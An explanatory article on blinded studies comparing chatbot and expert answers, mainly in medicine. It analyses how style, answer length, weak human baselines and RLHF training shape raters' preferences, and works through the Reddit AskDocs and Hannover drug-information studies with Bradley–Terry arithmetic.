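# Blinded Studies in Which Raters Prefer AI Answers to Expert Human Answers

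## How blinded comparisons work and what a preference could mean

In a blinded comparison, people called raters judge answers to a question without being told who or what wrote each one. Since 2023, researchers have run many such tests comparing an AI chatbot's answers with a human expert's, and the raters have often preferred the chatbot's. The experts whose answers they liked less include physicians, advice columnists, crisis responders and law professors.

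In medicine, raters often prefer AI answers, but not always. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies from 2023 and 2024, nearly all of them blinded, that compared the empathy of chatbots and health professionals. The AI replies scored significantly higher in 13 of them. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026), which drew partly on the same studies, found that AI did better on empathy in five of six direct comparisons. Most of this evidence concerns ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which are now old models. The preference can also reverse. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a study of advice about drug treatment, three evaluators preferred the physicians' answers to ChatGPT's in 97 to 100% of cases.

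So readers can conclude little from a chatbot winning a large share of the votes unless they also know how the researchers built the test and how the developers built the chatbot.

### Building the test

Researchers can take real questions from a public forum, a hospital's message portal or a newspaper column, with their vagueness and missing details intact. Choosing among them at random is safest, because a researcher who picks by hand may pick questions that suit one side. Howcroft and colleagues noted this risk in seven of their 15 studies, which used curated patient queries.

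For the human baseline, a researcher can collect existing expert answers or commission new ones. Experts wrote the existing answers for some other purpose, perhaps between two patients, and did not know they would be used in a comparison. Commissioning answers lets the researcher control time, length and pay, but experts who know that someone will grade their answers may write differently than they do at work.

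AI answers are easier to collect than expert answers. Researchers usually paste each question into a fresh session so that earlier conversation cannot affect the reply. *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023), the best-known of these studies, did this. The prompt matters a good deal, because if researchers ask the chatbot to be warm and thorough but don't ask the same of the physician, the study is partly a test of the instructions.

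Next the researcher removes telltale phrases, such as a statement by the chatbot that it is an AI. The writing style remains, and it may be enough for a rater to guess the source, which is called unblinding. *Style over Substance* (2026), an audit of preference data on descriptions of emotion, found that style was enough to identify which system had generated a text. A human reader may do worse than that statistical analysis, but a careful study still asks its raters to guess the source after they have voted and reports how often they were right.

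Unblinding matters because people may rate the same words differently when they believe an AI wrote them, which is known as the AI label effect. To separate this effect from that of the words themselves, Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, crossed the actual source of each reply with the source that raters believed it had. Some people read a chatbot's words as a physician's, and others read a physician's words as a chatbot's. A simple blinded comparison cannot separate the two effects because it tries to hide the source from raters.

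The researcher also randomizes the order of the two answers. If one source always came first, raters' habit of favoring the first answer would look like a preference for that source.

Last, raters either choose the better of two answers or rate each answer on a scale, typically 1 to 5. The share of choices that goes to one source is its preference rate. This rate measures how often a source's answers win, not by how much, so it would be 100% if every rater chose an answer for the same trivial advantage. Ratings give some idea of the size of the difference and can show that both answers were bad. But people use scales differently, and 14 of the 15 studies that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed measured empathy with tools that nobody had validated, often a single question. Both methods measure perceived quality, meaning how good raters think an answer is, not whether it is correct or would help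 the person who asked.

Readers cannot always check these steps from the published account. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues examined how research papers on long-form text generation describe their human evaluations. They read 284 papers in full and used a language model to help analyze more than 1,800 others. The papers often left out important details of the protocol.

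### The same kind of judgment trains the chatbot

Chatbots start out as language models that have learned to continue a piece of text. To make them useful in conversation, developers commonly apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), whose core methods Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces for readers with some quantitative background. In outline, RLHF goes like this:

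1. Developers train the language model on examples of instructions and good responses, so that it answers a question instead of merely continuing it.
2. The model produces two or more answers to the same prompt, and a person (a "labeler") picks the better one. From a large number of such choices the developers fit a reward model, a second model that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, higher for answers that people are likely to favor.
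3. The chatbot generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training process adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty usually keeps it from drifting too far from where it started.

Some developers skip the separate reward model and train on the pairs directly, but the raw material is still people's choices between answers.

Step 2 is nearly the same as the experiment described above, since a person reads two unsigned answers to one prompt and picks one. A chatbot has therefore been heavily optimized to do well in blinded comparisons before it enters one. The physician it competes against has had no similar training, so a win for the chatbot may show only that training for approval worked.

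People tend to prefer a correct answer when they can recognize one, so training for approval can improve the content of answers. But they cannot always recognize one. Preference data are not ground truth, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it, and a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Preferences are also relative, so one answer in a pair wins even when both are wrong. The reward model then adds its own errors. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models favor vague and jargon-heavy answers more than people do.

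Answers that please paid labelers may not please a study's raters, since a law professor may dislike what a labeler enjoyed. Newer models also receive a good deal of training on problems that a program can check, such as mathematics and code, where approval counts for less. But judgments of quality still have to supply much of the training signal for answers that no program can check, such as a letter of advice to someone whose marriage is failing.

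### Three explanations of a win

Suppose that raters prefer a chatbot's answer to a physician's in 77% of comparisons. One explanation is that the chatbot's answers had better content, meaning they were more accurate, more complete, or more relevant to the question. Another is that the content was much the same but the chatbot's style was more appealing, with longer answers, a tidier layout, or a kinder tone. A difference like this is called a style confound because it could explain the preference without any difference in content. A third explanation is that the human baseline was weak, since two lines typed by a tired volunteer are poor evidence of what a physician can write.

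Better content, better style and a weak baseline can all contribute to the same preference. A weak baseline affects both content and style, since a hurried answer is likely to be less thorough and more curt than a considered one. But the three explanations have different implications. If the chatbot's content was better, people with questions have a reason to consult it. If raters preferred its style, a physician might have won the same votes with a good editor's help. If the baseline was weak, the result mostly reflects the conditions under which the physician was writing.

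### Splitting the score

The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for predicting the outcome of paired contests, makes the split between content and style precise. It assigns each answer a score, r, and converts the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ converts the gap between two answers' scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Because only the gap matters, adding ten to both scores changes nothing, and two very bad answers can produce the same preference rate as two excellent ones.

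*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that economists have long used this formula, which they call the binary logit model, to study consumer choice. Developers use it to fit reward models by adjusting the scores to make labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. The same formula therefore describes both the chatbot's training and the blinded comparisons in which raters later prefer its answers.

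The next step is to divide the gap in two:

r_A − r_B = content gap + style gap

*Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, adjusts for style in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two unnamed AI models and vote. It adds terms to the Bradley–Terry calculation for each answer's length and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The length term is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their combined length, so 40 tokens (word fragments) against 20 counts as a large difference (0.33), while 520 against 500 counts as almost none (0.02). The calculation estimates how strongly each style feature affects votes and attributes the rest to the model that wrote the answer.

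Here is an invented case. A chatbot's content is slightly better than a physician's, by 0.2, and its style is much more appealing, by 1.0. The total gap is 1.2, and σ(1.2) is 77%. Now let an editor rewrite both answers so that their style is equal. The gap shrinks to 0.2 and the preference rate to 55%, which a study of modest size could not tell from a coin toss. Other combinations are just as instructive:

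| Content gap | Style gap | AI's preference rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 77% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 55% |
| 1.2 | 0 | 77% |
| −0.2 | 1.0 | 69% |
| 3.0 | 0 | 95% |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 98% |

A preference rate of 77% appears twice in the table, once for a chatbot that wins mainly on style and once for a chatbot that wins entirely on content, so the rate alone can't distinguish them. In the fourth row, the AI gets 69% of the votes even though its content is worse than the physician's. The same style gap adds 22 points in a close contest and 3 in a lopsided one, which is a reason to distrust any claim that style is worth a fixed number of percentage points.

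In this arithmetic, a weak baseline means a low r_B. If the invented physician had another ten minutes, and that time added 0.5 in content and 0.7 in style, the two answers would tie even though the AI's answer stayed the same.

The split is only as good as the line researchers draw between content and style, and drawing it takes judgment. Li and colleagues concede that what counts as a confounder is "to some extent up to our interpretation". Their analysis is also observational, so it cannot rule out that longer answers are preferred because they are better. An explanation that works through a problem step by step is longer than a bare answer, and often better. Arena's *Sentiment Control*, which extends the method to tone, has the same caveat. Separating content from style is harder for advice than for code. Sympathy may be a good part of the purpose of a reply to a frightened patient, so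 a researcher who counts it as style has already decided something the study was supposed to find out.

### Evidence that would tell them apart

The most direct way to test the effect of style is to rewrite the answers. An editor rewrites the physician's answer in the chatbot's style without adding facts, and the chatbot's answer in the physician's style without dropping any. Raters then judge all four versions blind. If they prefer the chatbot's style regardless of who supplied the content, style explains the chatbot's win. This is stronger evidence than a statistical correction because the researcher changes the style while keeping the content fixed. Li and colleagues hope to run randomized trials of this kind.

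If the chatbot's lead survives the rewriting, raters probably found its content more appealing, but that content may not be better. A detailed and plausible falsehood can win votes in any format, and the Bradley–Terry calculation would attribute those votes to content. Showing that the content is better requires a check that doesn't depend on whether anyone likes the answer: an answer key, specialists who search for errors, or a record of what happened to the people who followed the advice.

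To test the baseline, a researcher has to vary who writes the human answers and under what conditions. The same questions could go to an unpaid volunteer, to a paid specialist with half an hour per question, and to a specialist asked to write warmly and at length. Few studies go to that expense. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that claims of "super-human" AI often rest on human baselines that are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support them. At the least, a study should report who wrote the human answers, how long they had and what they thought the answers were for.

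### Whose preference it is

A Bradley–Terry score treats raters as interchangeable, which they are not. A 77% preference rate for the AI could mean that every rater leans moderately toward it, or that 77% of raters always choose it and the rest never do. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* warns that pooling preferences can act as a hidden rule about whose preferences count.

Lay raters know what they find clear and kind, but often cannot tell whether a dose or a legal deadline is right. Experts are more likely to catch such errors, but may not notice that a reply is cold if it looks normal to them. The two groups can reach opposite judgments, as they did in *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education*, which compared answers about inflammatory bowel disease. Physicians judged the doctors' answers more accurate, while patients slightly favored ChatGPT's. Patients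 also found the doctors' answers more empathetic, while physicians saw no difference in empathy.

Most raters of both kinds are third parties, judging replies written to somebody else. Howcroft and colleagues raise this as a weakness of the whole literature on empathy, which relies on clinicians, students and stand-ins for patients. Third-party raters can read one exchange after another calmly, without having to act on any of them. The person who asked knows what the question left out, may already have heard half of the advice, and must decide tonight whether to go to the emergency room. Four careful paragraphs that cover every possibility may look thorough to a rater, even if the person with the symptom only wants to know which possibility to worry about.

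Visitors to Chatbot Arena at least vote on answers to their own prompts, but they vote within moments of reading, before they have acted on the answers. Even people who need the answer are therefore reporting a first impression.

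## Physicians and ChatGPT on a public medical forum

Ayers and colleagues, a team based mostly at the University of California San Diego, ran the best-known of these studies. US privacy rules kept them from giving ChatGPT the messages that patients send their own doctors, so they used r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum with about 474,000 members where people post medical questions and volunteers reply. Moderators verify the credentials of health professionals, which then appear beside their answers.

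The team randomly selected 195 exchanges from October 2022, each with a question and a verified physician's first reply. On December 22 and 23, they gave the same questions to ChatGPT, which had been released about three weeks earlier and was then running on GPT-3.5.

Four physicians and a nurse practitioner did the rating. Three of the five judged each exchange, which makes 585 evaluations. A rater read the question and both answers, chose the better answer, and then scored each one from 1 to 5 for the quality of its information and for its "empathy or bedside manner". They chose the chatbot's answer 78.6% of the time, and its scores were higher too:

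| | Physicians | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average quality | 3.26 | 4.13 |
| Quality good or very good | 22.1% | 78.5% |
| Quality less than acceptable | 27.2% | 2.6% |
| Average empathy | 2.15 | 3.65 |
| Empathetic or very empathetic | 4.6% | 45.1% |

The typical physician's reply scored about 3 on the quality scale, meaning acceptable, and the typical chatbot reply scored about 4, meaning good. The gap in empathy was much wider. Ayers and colleagues found that empathetic replies were 9.8 times as common from the chatbot. The ratio is that large mainly because hardly any physician's reply reached the cutoff for being counted as empathetic. More than half of the chatbot's replies also missed it.

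The chatbot's lead is too large for chance to be a plausible explanation. The reported margin of error, 75.0 to 81.8%, is about what 585 independent votes would give. Three votes on the same exchange are not really independent, so the margin should be somewhat wider, but the chatbot would still be far ahead. The small number of raters is a more serious problem. All 585 evaluations came from five clinicians, and having them rate more exchanges would not have shown whether other clinicians share their preferences.

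### The length gap

The physicians' replies averaged 52 words and the chatbot's 211. A quarter of the physicians' replies had 17 words or fewer. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study comparing physician and AI chatbot responses*, Mirella Lapata, a professor of natural language processing at the University of Edinburgh, objected that without a control for length nobody could know whether the raters had judged style or content.

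Ayers and colleagues did look at length. They recalculated the preference rate using only the exchanges in which the physician had written more than the median number of words, and again using only the longest quarter of physicians' replies. The chatbot's lead shrank each time. The log-odds of a preference rate p, ln(p / (1 − p)), convert it back into the gap between two scores in the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the three results easier to compare:

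| Physicians' replies included | Chatbot's preference rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| All | 78.6% | 1.30 |
| Longer than the median | 71.4% | 0.92 |
| Longest quarter | 62.0% | 0.49 |

On this scale the chatbot lost about three-fifths of its lead. Because the groups overlap, subtraction shows where the loss happened. If the chatbot won 78.6% overall and 71.4% against the longer half of physician replies, it must have won about 86% against the shorter half. Similarly, it won about 81% against replies between the median and the longest quarter. So the preference rate changed little until the physician's reply was in the longest quarter, where it dropped by almost 20 points. Raters may have seen little difference between a reply of 15 words and one of 50, since both are short.

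The table does not reliably measure how much length helped the chatbot, and its trend does not justify concluding that equally long replies would have tied.

The longest quarter of the physicians' replies began at around 62 words, while three-quarters of the chatbot's replies had at least 168. The published figures also limit how long that quarter can have been on average. If all the physicians' replies averaged 52 words, the averages of the four quarters must add up to 208. Every reply in the two middle quarters had at least 17 words, so the longest quarter can have averaged at most about 174, and something like 125 is more realistic. Even the physicians' longest replies were therefore usually a good deal shorter than the chatbot's, and a comparison at equal length might have cut the chatbot's lead further.

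The other difficulty is that physicians who wrote more probably also thought more and gave more information, so the chatbot may have lost partly on content. Ruben and colleagues reprint one of the longer replies, to a 28-year-old who might have had an untreated narrowing of the aorta and had read that people with the condition live to 35 on average. The physician explained that the figure describes people who never get treatment, listed the complications that usually cause death, and pointed out that the patient seemed to have none of them. ChatGPT's reply was sympathetic and sensible, but it never mentioned the figure that had caused the panic. If raters preferred the physician in cases like this, they had a good reason unrelated to length.

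James Davenport, a professor of information technology at the University of Bath, told the Science Media Centre that it was "not clear that an equivalent length comparison would favour ChatGPT". It is equally unclear that raters would prefer the physicians' answers if both were the same length.

A better test limits the length of the chatbot's answers. In *Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Cancer Questions From Social Media*, Chen, Parsa and colleagues (2024) took 200 cancer questions from the same forum and told three chatbots to keep to the physicians' average length. GPT-3.5's answers averaged 136 words and the physicians' averaged 125. Cancer specialists who did not know the source still scored GPT-3.5 higher, by 3.25 to 3.00 on quality and 3.17 to 2.43 on empathy. Those leads are much smaller than the 0.87 and 1.50 points in the earlier study. GPT-3.5 and the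 physicians did not differ significantly on medical accuracy, but GPT-4, which averaged 140 words, scored significantly higher than the physicians.

So a chatbot can lead without writing much more than physicians, at least on these scales. It is harder to say how much of the shrinkage came from length, because the questions and raters were different and these physicians wrote more than twice as much as those in the earlier study. The lengths also matched only on average, so a physician's 20-word answer was still compared with a chatbot answer of about 136 words.

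Patients' ratings give another reason to doubt that length explains everything. In *Patient perceptions of empathy in physician and artificial intelligence chatbot responses*, Chen, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) asked 45 people who had or had had cancer to rate the empathy of replies to 100 of these questions. The physicians' replies averaged 2.01. Those from Anthropic's Claude 1 averaged 3.35 with 192 words, and those from Claude 2 averaged 3.72 with only 152. According to the study's *Supplementary Online Content* (2025), word count accounted for between 1 and 13% of the variation in empathy scores within each set of replies. But the researchers had instructed the chatbots to be empathetic, while the physicians on Reddit had received no such instruction.

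### A head injury, a cough and a toothpick

Ayers and colleagues printed six of the 195 exchanges along with their scores, but summarized the patients' questions to protect their identities. These six show roughly what the raters were choosing between. Each score is the average of three raters' scores.

| Question | Raters who chose ChatGPT | Quality (ChatGPT / physician) | Empathy (ChatGPT / physician) |
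|---|---|---|---|
| Swallowed toothpick | 3 of 3 | 4.67 / 3.33 | 4.33 / 2.00 |
| Blow to the head | 3 of 3 | 4.33 / 4.67 | 4.67 / 2.33 |
| Bleach in the eye | 3 of 3 | 4.00 / 3.33 | 4.67 / 2.33 |
| Lump on the penis | 3 of 3 | 5.00 / 3.33 | 3.33 / 1.67 |
| Bleeding and painful swelling | 2 of 3 | 4.00 / 3.00 | 2.00 / 1.33 |
| Cough lasting weeks | 1 of 3 | 4.00 / 3.67 | 3.00 / 2.67 |

In the head injury example, someone had run into a metal bar and had a lump, a headache and a sore neck. The physician gave no greeting or sympathy, listed eight warning signs, such as vomiting, confusion and weakness in the limbs, and told the person to rush to the emergency room if any of them appeared in the next 24 hours. ChatGPT wrote several paragraphs. It advised the person to get examined in any case, explained what a concussion is, listed warning signs, and suggested resting and avoiding contact sports.

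The raters gave the physician the higher average score for quality, 4.67 against 4.33, yet all three again preferred the chatbot's answer. With three raters, that difference is a single point in total, which is too small to make much of. Still, at least one rater must have scored the physician's information higher and chosen the chatbot's answer anyway. The chatbot led by seven points in total on empathy, which probably explains the raters' preference.

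Even in this example, tone and substance cannot be fully separated. ChatGPT's list included seizures and clear fluid from the nose or ears, which the physician's did not, and ChatGPT gave advice about the sore neck the patient had reported. A rater could have preferred ChatGPT's answer for those reasons and still thought the physician's short list was better information.

In the exchange about a cough, by contrast, the chatbot scored a little higher on both scales but lost two of the three votes. It had recommended fluids, a humidifier, over-the-counter medicine and a visit to a health care provider. The physician had named a drug to try, warned about its rebound effect, and suggested that a cough that gets worse at night might be mild asthma. Perhaps the raters liked having a specific idea to follow up, which neither scale measured directly. Maria Liakata, a professor at Queen Mary University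 of London, complained to the Science Media Centre that "Which response is better?" is a vague question, and this exchange supports her criticism.

Across the six exchanges, the votes follow the gap in empathy more closely than the gap in quality. The chatbot lost votes only where its lead on empathy was under a point, and it won every vote on the head injury despite scoring lower on quality. Six examples chosen for publication can't establish a pattern for the other 189, but they suggest caution about treating a vote as a judgment of medical content.

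The quality scores also deserve some caution. Davenport thought the physician's reply about the toothpick was more accurate. The physician wrote that it had probably passed into the intestines, while ChatGPT made the stronger and riskier claim that a person without symptoms could safely assume it had passed through the digestive system altogether. The raters nonetheless scored ChatGPT 1.34 points higher on quality. In the case of bleeding and swelling, where the actual diagnosis is unknown, the physician suggested an infected pilonidal cyst, a pocket of infection near the tailbone. ChatGPT listed conditions from hemorrhoids to anal cancer, including infections and abscesses in general, but did not mention a pilonidal cyst. Its answer again received the higher quality score.

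Raters may also have let one impression of an answer influence another. They scored the answers after choosing the one they preferred, and their quality and empathy scores had a fairly strong correlation of 0.59 for the physicians' replies and a weaker one of 0.32 for the chatbot's. Raters may have given curt physicians lower quality scores because of their tone, though physicians who took more trouble could equally have been both kinder and more informative.

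### The raters and what they checked

All five raters were coauthors of the paper. According to its author contributions, two of them, Dennis Faix and Davey Smith, also helped conceive and design the study, so at least some of the raters knew that one answer in every pair came from a chatbot. A third, Michael Hogarth, reported advising a company that makes health care chatbots. Ayers and colleagues list the raters' coauthorship as a possible source of bias, though none of this shows that anyone voted dishonestly.

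Raters may have been able to tell which answers came from ChatGPT. The researchers removed phrases in which ChatGPT identified itself as an AI, but one answer was still typically four times as long as the other. Davenport thought the length and style "surely made it obvious in practice", and Robert Shmerling, the physician who wrote Harvard Health's *Can AI answer medical questions better than your doctor?*, thought the blinding had probably failed for at least some answers. The published paper includes no count of raters' guesses that would settle the question. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, evaluators did guess, and they recognized at least 98.6% of the chatbot's answers. The physicians still outperformed ChatGPT in that study, so recognizing a chatbot's answers doesn't necessarily lead evaluators to rate them higher.

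Some of the raters were enthusiastic about ChatGPT after the study. Aaron Goodman, an oncologist among them, called it "a prescription I'd like to give to my inbox" in the Qualcomm Institute's press release, *Study finds ChatGPT outperforms physicians in providing high-quality, empathetic advice*. An enthusiastic rater who recognizes the chatbot's answer may rate it more generously. The study could easily have avoided this concern by using raters who were not otherwise involved in it.

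A larger gap is that the study did not score accuracy separately. In the version of the article that first appeared online, Ayers and colleagues wrote that evaluators "did not assess the chatbot responses for accuracy or fabricated information". They softened this in the final version, writing that raters had not checked either side's accuracy "independently and specifically" but had considered it as part of quality. A health professional will notice a glaring error while reading, but a made-up detail in a fluent paragraph is easy to miss without looking up each claim.

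### Volunteers answering strangers

The physicians on r/AskDocs were a weak human baseline. They were unpaid, did not know the patient, had no medical record to consult, and would never see the outcome. They wrote in public, in the curt style of an internet forum. Davenport observed that the doctors in the printed examples made no attempt at empathy, while ChatGPT's developers had built it for one-to-one conversation. In *Machine-Made Empathy?*, a letter to the journal that published the study, Vannacci, Bonaiuti and Ravaldi (2023) suggested that the comparison would have been fairer if the researchers had told the chatbot to write like a Reddit user.

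Judging only a single reply also put the physicians at a disadvantage. Ruben and colleagues noticed that 12 of the physicians' 195 replies asked for further information, which is often the right first step in a clinic but looks like a failure to answer in a test that stops there.

In the press release, the team defended the exchanges as reflecting their own clinical experience. That may be true of the questions, but it is harder to believe of the answers. In the paper, the team names the use of forum exchanges as the study's main limitation.

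Physicians may write longer answers when patients pay. Burns, Bice and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots*, took 100 exchanges from a telehealth site where patients pay to ask questions. Physicians there averaged 194 words, nearly four times as many as the volunteers on Reddit. But newer chatbots also write more. In May 2025, GPT-4o averaged 477 words on the same questions and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 889. Burns and colleagues did not ask anyone which answers they preferred, so their figures show only that a large gap in length can remain even when physicians have more incentive to write.

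### Lay readers and the name on the answer

No patients rated the answers in the original study. Ruben and colleagues partly filled that gap in December 2025 by showing 65 of the same exchanges to members of the public. They picked the exchanges at random after excluding replies that asked for more information, and the sample resembled the full set in length and original scores.

The researchers recruited 2,484 people in the United States through two online platforms and kept the 1,454 who passed a set of checks. Each participant read one question and one reply, imagined being the patient, and rated the reply from 1 to 5. The researchers varied the reply's actual author (ChatGPT or a physician) independently of the author they named to the participant. Participants didn't compare two answers, so the study has no preference rate to compare with the original 78.6%.

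These were the average scores for empathy:

| Actual author | Stated author: chatbot | Stated author: physician |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.30 | 3.65 |
| Physician | 2.33 | 2.58 |

ChatGPT's replies scored about one point higher than the physicians' replies under the same label (down a column). Replies from either source scored about 0.3 points higher when they were labeled as a physician's (across a row). ChatGPT's replies scored highest when participants believed a physician had written them, but they also beat the physicians' replies when both were labeled correctly, by 3.30 to 2.58. Ratings of quality, trust and liking followed the same pattern.

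This is relevant to the doubts about blinding in the original study. If those raters had recognized every chatbot answer and reacted as these participants did, recognition would have reduced the chatbot's lead, and the 78.6% would be an underestimate. But the original raters may have reacted differently, since they were clinicians with an interest in the technology.

Averaged over the two labels, these lay readers rated ChatGPT about 0.9 points higher on quality, compared with 0.87 among the health professionals. The two studies labeled their scales differently, so the close match is partly luck. Still, the lay readers found much the same gap as the professionals, even though they mostly could not tell whether the medical advice was right. The chatbot's advantage in content may have been plain enough for anyone to see, or the professionals may have been responding largely to things a lay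 reader also notices, such as thoroughness and care in the writing.

The researchers dropped everyone who misremembered the stated author, which probably makes the effect of the name look larger than it would be among inattentive readers. This left 978 people who believed they were reading a physician and 476 who believed they were reading a chatbot. If the checks removed more people from the chatbot groups, the two sets may differ in ways that random assignment was supposed to prevent. The paper's overall averages for empathy, 3.25 for ChatGPT and 2.60 for the physicians, are also hard to reconcile with the table above, because 3.25 is lower than both of ChatGPT's group averages. ChatGPT scored higher than the physicians in both sets of figures.

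### Thirteen features of the replies

Ruben and colleagues also tried to find out what people liked in the chatbot's replies. Eleven trained students, who did not know that any of the replies came from a chatbot, scored them on 13 features from 1 (not present) to 3 (very present). Cohen's d expresses each difference in standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.8 or more a large effect.

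As a rough test, a feature counts as style if an editor who knew no medicine could have added it to the physician's reply. The last column of this table shows the result for each feature.

| Feature | Physicians | ChatGPT | Size of difference (d) | Could an editor supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seems hurried | 2.42 | 1.11 | 1.82 | Yes, by removing it |
| Personalized, active listening | 1.56 | 2.41 | 1.57 | Partly |
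| Collaborative language | 1.42 | 2.37 | 1.56 | Yes |
| Encourages follow-up | 1.61 | 2.71 | 1.44 | Partly |
| Structured response | 1.29 | 2.04 | 1.38 | Partly |
| Biomedical information | 1.51 | 2.07 | 1.28 | No |
| Nonjudgmental language | 1.58 | 2.15 | 0.84 | Yes |
| Validation or concern | 1.19 | 1.81 | 0.79 | Yes |
| Psychosocial or emotional information | 1.20 | 1.65 | 0.78 | Partly |
| Praise for seeking help | 1.09 | 1.26 | 0.66 | Yes |
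| Reassurance | 1.46 | 1.75 | 0.44 | Partly |
| Directive language | 1.78 | 1.58 | 0.32 | Partly |
| Medical jargon | 1.28 | 1.28 | 0.01 | Yes |

The biggest difference was that the physicians seemed rushed. This is a matter of style, but volunteers replying in their spare time are likely to seem rushed, so it also supports the explanation that the human baseline was weak.

Biomedical information is the most clearly substantive of the qualities scored, and ChatGPT's answers contained more of it than the physicians' did. This makes it harder to attribute the preference for ChatGPT to charm alone. However, the students scored how much information was present and did not check whether it was correct.

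Several features of the answers involve both style and medical content. A structured response, as the researchers defined it, gives step-by-step guidance and a clear breakdown of what to do, so it requires medical knowledge as well as formatting. Reassurance is kind in tone, but "it is unlikely that you will go blind" is also a medical prediction, and its value depends on whether it is true. Encouraging follow-up can be a considered judgment that this patient needs a doctor this week, or it can be a stock phrase. GPT-3.5 recommended seeing a health care provider in all six of the printed exchanges, sometimes only if symptoms appeared. Physicians used slightly more directive language, which is consistent with their willingness to tell people that something could wait until Monday.

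Some of the 13 differences in the table may only reflect the difference in reply length. The students considered both how often a feature appeared and how strong it was, and a 211-word reply has more room for nearly any feature than a 52-word one. Ruben and colleagues did not adjust for word count.

The researchers then combined the features into broader groups and tested which groups predicted the public's empathy ratings. For the physicians' replies, these groups accounted for 62% of the variation. Warmth and lack of hurry predicted higher ratings, as did structure together with encouragement to follow up. For ChatGPT's replies, the groups accounted for only 22%, and warmth was again a predictor. The group made up of biomedical information and jargon did not significantly predict empathy ratings for either set of replies. The researchers did not run these tests on quality ratings, so the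 results don't show whether the extra medical information made ChatGPT's answers seem better informed.

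## Medical comparisons beyond the public forum

Unlike the physicians on Reddit, who answered strangers in their spare time, the drug information centre at Hannover Medical School in Germany answers questions from hospital doctors. Most of the questions are about a particular patient, such as whether a new drug will interact with the ones the patient already takes. A team of physicians and pharmacists drafts each answer, and a senior physician approves it before it goes out. Each answer usually takes between 30 minutes and two hours.

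*Human vs. artificial intelligence* tested ChatGPT on 70 consecutive queries that the centre received between June and October 2023, using GPT-3.5, as in the Reddit study. Three doctors judged the answers blind. One had a year of professional experience, another had four years, and the third, a clinical pharmacologist, had 23.

The three doctors preferred the physicians' answer in 69, 68 and 70 of the 70 cases, which left the chatbot with three votes out of 210. Each doctor gave the physicians a median of 5 out of 5 for quality of information and the chatbot a median of 2. The chatbot's answers lost despite being longer, with a median of 186 words against the physicians' 77. The gap was similar on Reddit, where raters preferred the longer answers.

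The doctors also marked every answer in which they found something factually wrong:

| Rater's experience | Physicians' answers with an error | ChatGPT's answers with an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 of 70 (6%) | 32 of 70 (46%) |
| 4 years | 5 of 70 (7%) | 23 of 70 (33%) |
| 23 years | 12 of 70 (17%) | 39 of 70 (56%) |

The specialist found the most errors in both the chatbot's and the physicians' answers. But the doctor with one year of experience found more chatbot errors than the doctor with four, so expertise doesn't fully explain the differences between raters. The raters often disagreed about which answers were wrong, with agreement of 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also sometimes counted an omission as an error, which probably inflated the physicians' figures. So the true error rates are uncertain, but every rater found at least three times as many faulty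 answers from the chatbot as from the physicians.

ChatGPT and the physicians also made different kinds of errors. ChatGPT described Actrapid, an insulin, as a painkiller, and tazobactam, which doctors give alongside an antibiotic, as a sedative. The physicians' worst errors were omissions, such as failing to mention that a patient's blood pressure drug might be causing depression.

The researchers entered the queries in German, with the doctors' abbreviations unexplained, although GPT-3.5 was trained mostly on English text. This may have made its answers worse, but it probably does not explain most of the gap. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* cites an earlier study in which Morath and colleagues translated 50 German drug queries into English first and still found that 38% of ChatGPT's answers were false.

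It also cites a Danish study by Helgestad and colleagues that is harder to reconcile with the Hannover result. That study also used clinicians' questions to a drug advice service, and its evaluators rated GPT-3.5's answer as at least equal to the physician's in 39 of 49 cases, and GPT-4's in 48 of 49. The evaluators knew which answers came from the chatbot and were not independent of the study, so their favorable ratings deserve somewhat less weight. But in practice, the Hannover raters also knew which answers were the chatbot's.

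### When every rater can spot the chatbot

The Hannover researchers asked their raters to identify the AI's answer in each of the 70 pairs. The raters were right 69, 70 and 70 times, when guessing would have given about 35, so the blinding was ineffective.

Recognition matters because of the AI label effect. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024) showed 2,280 participants identical medical advice, varying only the stated source, and found a bias against AI even when a physician had supposedly supervised it. The Hannover raters had further reasons to lean against AI, because they coauthored their study with clinical pharmacologists from the medical school whose service supplied the human answers. A rater who expects a chatbot to invent facts may also check its answers more closely, so recognition could have inflated the chatbot's error counts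 as well as the votes against it.

The Bradley–Terry model gives a rough idea of how much damage this could have done. The gap between two answers' scores now has a third part:

observed gap = content gap + style gap + bias against the recognized AI

The physicians won 207 of 210 votes, or 98.6%, which corresponds to a gap of ln(207/3), about 4.2. Subtracting a bias of a given size from 4.2 gives the preference rate that raters would have produced without it:

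| Size of bias | Physicians' share of votes if the answers were equally good | Physicians' share in Hannover without the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 98.6% |
| 1 | 73% | 96% |
| 2 | 88% | 90% |
| 3 | 95% | 77% |

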